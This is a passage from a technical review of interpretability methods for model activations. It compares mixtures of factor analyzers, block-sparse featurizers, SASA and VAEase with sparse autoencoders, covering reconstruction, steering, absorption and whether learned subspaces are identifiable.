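| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
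| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DBM uses labelled examples to learn which coordinates to edit, and DAS uses them to learn a whole subspace. The mixture did better than the SAE in every row, but worse than plain PCA on answer position in Llama.

These results provide little evidence about the large mixtures. For this benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. Combining centres with local subspaces added nothing on the RAVEL tasks, where a single factor analyzer and the centres alone each did as well as the full mixture. The results for answer position are better evidence for the combination. In Gemma, the single analyzer scored 35%, the centres alone 39%, and the full mixture 80%.

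To steer a model, they moved the activation part of the way to a centre:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

On the weekday circle, this removes Monday while adding Thursday, so it can reach Thursday exactly, which pushing along a Thursday atom cannot do. On Gemma, the median steering score was about twice that of SAE features. On Llama, it was about a third higher, though results were weaker at layer 8. Prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 still did better, and using more regions did not consistently help.

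The steering test may make the mixture look better than it is. Setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces the entire activation, including any concepts that should have stayed, but the only prompt was "I think that", which had little to preserve. The scoring followed AxBench in rating the concept and fluency, but left out its rating of whether the model still did what the user had asked.

### One region for several concepts

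Suppose that weekdays and months lie on two circles in perpendicular planes, and that every sentence mentions one of each. A mixture could fit the resulting activations in several ways:

- With 84 regions, one for each combination, no unit stands for Monday in general.
- With seven regions, one for each weekday, two local directions in every region can follow the month. But March then has a separate representation in each region, and nothing links the seven.
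- With one region and four local directions, a single unit contains both circles, and nothing marks which part of it is the weekday.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on synthetic data in *Structuring Sparsity*. The team is mostly at Goodfire and includes several people who worked on the paper by Bhalla and colleagues. The data follow that paper's additive model, and each activation is the sum of points from four of 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the shapes are line segments and half are curved or multi-dimensional. Together they need about 238 dimensions, so they are in superposition, unlike the shapes in the earlier benchmark.

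For each shape, Fel and colleagues measured how well its best-matching unit reconstructed the shape's contribution. The mixture had an average $R^2$ of 0.38. Its weights add to 1, so they represent uncertainty about which single region is responsible and cannot show that four shapes are present together. Giving each combination its own region would take more than ten million regions. When the researchers kept the subspaces the mixture had learned but added them freely, the score rose to 0.88. The subspaces were therefore useful, and the low score came mainly from how the mixture combined them.

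This test puts mixtures at a disadvantage by design, and real activations may not be sums of this kind. But when Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of factor analyzers on real activations, from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, it explained only about 55% of the variance, whereas ordinary SAEs explained at least 84%.

The reconstruction errors that Shafran and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with that figure. At layer 22 of the same model, their largest mixture had an error of 0.045, against 0.038 for a public SAE. If that SAE explained 85% of the variance, the mixture would explain about 82%. A smaller mixture or shorter training might account for the lower figure. They also write that SAEs always had the lower error, but in their results the largest mixture had the lower error at two of four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even $k$-means had less than a third of the SAE's error, which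 suggests that something went wrong with the SAE there.

### Blocks that fire together

A block-sparse featurizer keeps the sum and changes what sparsity counts. Fel and colleagues divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ atoms. All atoms in a block fire together, with positive or negative strengths, and the reconstruction adds up the active blocks. Whether block $g$ fires depends only on its norm $\|z_g\|$, the length of its list of strengths. They built three versions:

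- The Vanilla version has an ordinary linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, as TopK does for single atoms.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ largest, but makes the atoms within each block perpendicular and uses the same vectors, apart from one overall scale, for encoding and decoding.
- The Group Lasso version has no fixed number of active blocks. It adds a penalty on the sum of the norms and multiplies each block's strengths by $\max(1 - \theta/\|z_g\|,\, 0)$, where $\theta$ is a threshold.

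The Group Lasso shrinks a block without changing its direction. With $\theta = 1$, the strengths $(3, 4)$ become $(2.4, 3.2)$. Lowering each strength by 1, as an $\ell_1$ penalty tends to do, would give $(2, 3)$ and turn the vector by about three degrees.

Penalizing the norm of a block of atoms removes one reason for dividing a circle. Under an $\ell_1$ penalty, extra atoms between two perpendicular ones lower the average penalty per point. With a block of two atoms, the norm is 1 at every point of the unit circle, so extra atoms cannot lower the penalty. Allowing negative strengths also helps, because two atoms can then capture a circle that surrounds the offset.

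Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity from the additive model. Suppose each concept is absent with probability $1 - \pi$ and otherwise takes any value in a $b$-dimensional ball $\mathcal{B}$ with equal probability, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B})\Big) .$$

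The penalty applies to each block, regardless of how strengths are distributed within it. The derivation assumes the additive model, so it supports using blocks only if that model is roughly right.

On the synthetic shapes, blocks did far better than the alternatives:

| Method | Average $R^2$ per shape |
|---|---|
| Best possible, given the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
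| SMixAE, another subspace method | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

Allowing negative strengths in SMixAE and selecting its units by norm raised its score to 0.85. Each method's score comes from the best setting found in a search. The best setting for the Vanilla version was four active blocks of four atoms, which matches the four shapes in each activation, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a real network.

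### Description length and typical size

Accuracy alone can't determine the best block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct better if the number of active blocks stays the same. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. With $G$ blocks, $k$ of them active, the total is

$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k} + \text{bits for the strengths} + \text{bits for the remaining error} + \text{a share of the dictionary} .$$

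The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks, and it is where blocks save the most. Identifying 64 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If all 32,768 atoms are grouped into blocks of four, identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. Larger blocks need more bits for the strengths, so at some size they no longer save bits overall.

On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the Grassmannian version produced its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four atoms, and the Vanilla version with blocks of one to three. With one atom per block, the Vanilla version is just an SAE that allows negative strengths. Descriptions were only slightly longer at other sizes, so Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks help in general than that any exact size is best.

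They also report that DINOv3 concepts typically have two to four dimensions, since blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three. The estimate of three comes from the stable rank, which gives little weight to weaker directions. The effective rank, also measured in the study, implies that Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions. So a typical block probably has about three strong directions and several weaker ones.

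A block from an older image model, InceptionV1, shows this pattern. Earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE features that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations. One 16-dimensional Grassmannian block stayed active at all orientations and contained the whole loop. As the orientation made one full turn, one part of the block's contribution went round once, another twice and a third three times. These parts held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each part needs its own plane, so the loop fills at least six dimensions, although most of the variance lies in one plane. In a control that replaced the two faster parts with random noise, each held only 0.04% of the variance, so these parts are a property of the network. They resemble the ripples that Karkada and colleagues predicted for cyclic concepts in language.

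Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun and searched DINOv3 for blocks that changed with the light. They found one whose norm followed the true brightness across different objects. Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms, but the comparison isn't quite even, because they used labels to choose the best direction inside a block for each class, whereas an atom has only one direction.

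These results all come from image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are the wrong assumption to apply directly to language, because the structure there may be hierarchical or change over time.

### A penalty on rank

Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders, or SASA, bring a similar design to language models. Dalili and Mahdavi divide the atoms into groups, keep the $s$ groups with the largest norms, and add a penalty on the number of directions that each group uses. If $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of group $k$, the loss is

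$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_* ,$$

averaged over activations. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up how strongly the group's map acts along each of its main directions, so directions that contribute little shrink towards zero.

The penalty also discourages duplicate groups. Block sparsity by itself would allow two blocks to span the same plane and each take half of a circle, with no increase in loss. In SASA, the penalty would count the plane twice, once for each group. For a unit circle with $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, a single group reaches a loss of 0.19. If one group covers the left and right quarters and another covers the top and bottom, the best loss is about 0.33.

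Dalili and Mahdavi prove this in general for a single concept. Suppose the concept's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $d_i$ dimensions, one group is active at a time, and each group has at least $d_i$ atoms. If $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/d_i$, every dictionary with the lowest possible loss sends almost all inputs to the same group, and that group's map spans exactly the concept's subspace. This is much stronger than any result for ordinary SAEs on a circle, because it shows that one group recovers the concept's whole subspace. But real activations contain several concepts at once, and the theorem doesn't show that a trained encoder would then pick the right groups. It also applies only to dictionaries with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find.

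On GPT-2, they compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. All had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active strengths per token, which SASA arranged as 20 active groups of six. For each measure, the table gives the best of the three ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
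| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families include weekdays, colours and countries. The absorption scores for these families give SASA an advantage, because each group of six SASA atoms is scored as one unit while the atoms of ordinary SAEs are scored separately. The first-letter test uses individual strengths in every model, so it is better evidence that SASA reduces absorption.

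SASA's reconstruction loses 1.3% of the language model's performance, about four times as much as the best ordinary SAE does. Its description scores may be lower simply because a group that responds to several related things is harder to describe in one sentence.

Steering with a group affected the intended concept. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%, while removing a weekday or random subspace hardly changed it. Adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 6% to 79% on prompts where months were unlikely. The group therefore matters for producing month names in general, but these tests don't check whether moving around the group's ring changes which month the model names.

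The rank penalty worked only partly in a synthetic test. It reduced the effective rank of groups matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still much too high. Groups matched to eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9. On GPT-2, reducing the group size from six to two raised mean absorption in the concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly the level of ordinary SAEs.

### Switching dimensions on and off

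VAEase builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each coordinate of the code a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distribution. Training pushes coordinates that carry no information towards pure noise with $\sigma = 1$. The decoder has to ignore noisy coordinates, so it tends to ignore the same ones for every input. This is a poor fit for data in which different inputs need different coordinates.

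The remedy from Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, is to multiply each coordinate by $1 - \sigma$ before it reaches the decoder:

$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \sigma) \odot z .$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. If a coordinate is unused, its $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the decoder receives almost zero from that coordinate, while a used coordinate has $\sigma$ close to 0 and passes through nearly unchanged. The set of active coordinates can now vary between inputs, as it does in an SAE.

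Lu and colleagues prove that for certain data on a union of low-dimensional manifolds, the best solutions recover the manifold structure and adapt to each manifold separately. In their experiments, VAEase estimated manifold dimensions accurately. It also produced sparser codes than comparable SAEs without a larger reconstruction error, including on language model activations.

Modeling activations as a union of manifolds still doesn't separate the features that add together within each activation. If every sentence mentions a weekday and a month, for example, the activations lie on a single two-dimensional surface. VAEase could correctly find two active dimensions without matching one to weekdays and the other to months. Its decoder can also be a deep network, so a coordinate may not correspond to a fixed direction that researchers could add to an activation.

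### What the data determine

Larger units leave fewer arbitrary choices than single atoms, but they don't remove them all:

| Method | What the data can fix | What stays arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | the local subspace of a region | axes within it, and where one region of a smooth curve ends |
| Block-sparse featurizer | a concept's subspace, if the block has the right size | axes within it, and how concepts and blocks match up at other sizes |
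| SASA | a concept's subspace, proved for one concept alone | axes within it |
| VAEase | the number of dimensions of each manifold | probably the coordinates on it |

In the first three methods, the axes within a subspace are arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the coordinates to match gives the same contribution to the reconstruction. This is mostly harmless, since the distance between Monday and Tuesday doesn't depend on the axes. Fel and colleagues choose axes afterwards by applying PCA to a block's contributions. If the contributions are spread evenly around a circle, PCA doesn't determine the axes, because the variance is the same in every direction.

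The borders between regions are a more serious problem. If data are spread evenly around a circle with equal noise in all directions, rotating all the centres and subspaces of a mixture together doesn't change the probability it assigns to the data. The regions can therefore start and end anywhere on the circle, just as the patches of an SAE can. Initialisation also affects the result. Shafran and colleagues found an average distance between centres of 144 when they initialised from random activations, 108 with $k$-means and 72 from random noise.

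A block avoids this problem if it spans the whole circle, because rotating a plane within itself gives the same plane. But a block that is too large can include other concepts. One SASA group in GPT-2, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different part of the group's space. If blocks are too small, the way they divide the space is arbitrary again. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six dimensions, so two blocks of three would have to split it, and they could do so in infinitely many ways that reconstruct the curve equally well.

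Larger groups are a big improvement, but one concept can still involve several of them. For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight groups that respond to the names of months, compared with 77 features in an ordinary SAE. Two of the eight supplied 67% of the total, and the strongest contained a complete ring of months in calendar order.

Another training run might find different groups. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their GPT-2 models from three seeds and got similar first-letter absorption each time, but different groups could produce similar scores. A direct test would match the groups from two runs and measure the angles between their subspaces. If both runs found the weekday plane, the angles would be close to zero even if the atoms pointed in different directions within it. Large angles would mean that the data don't determine the subspaces either, at least under current training.
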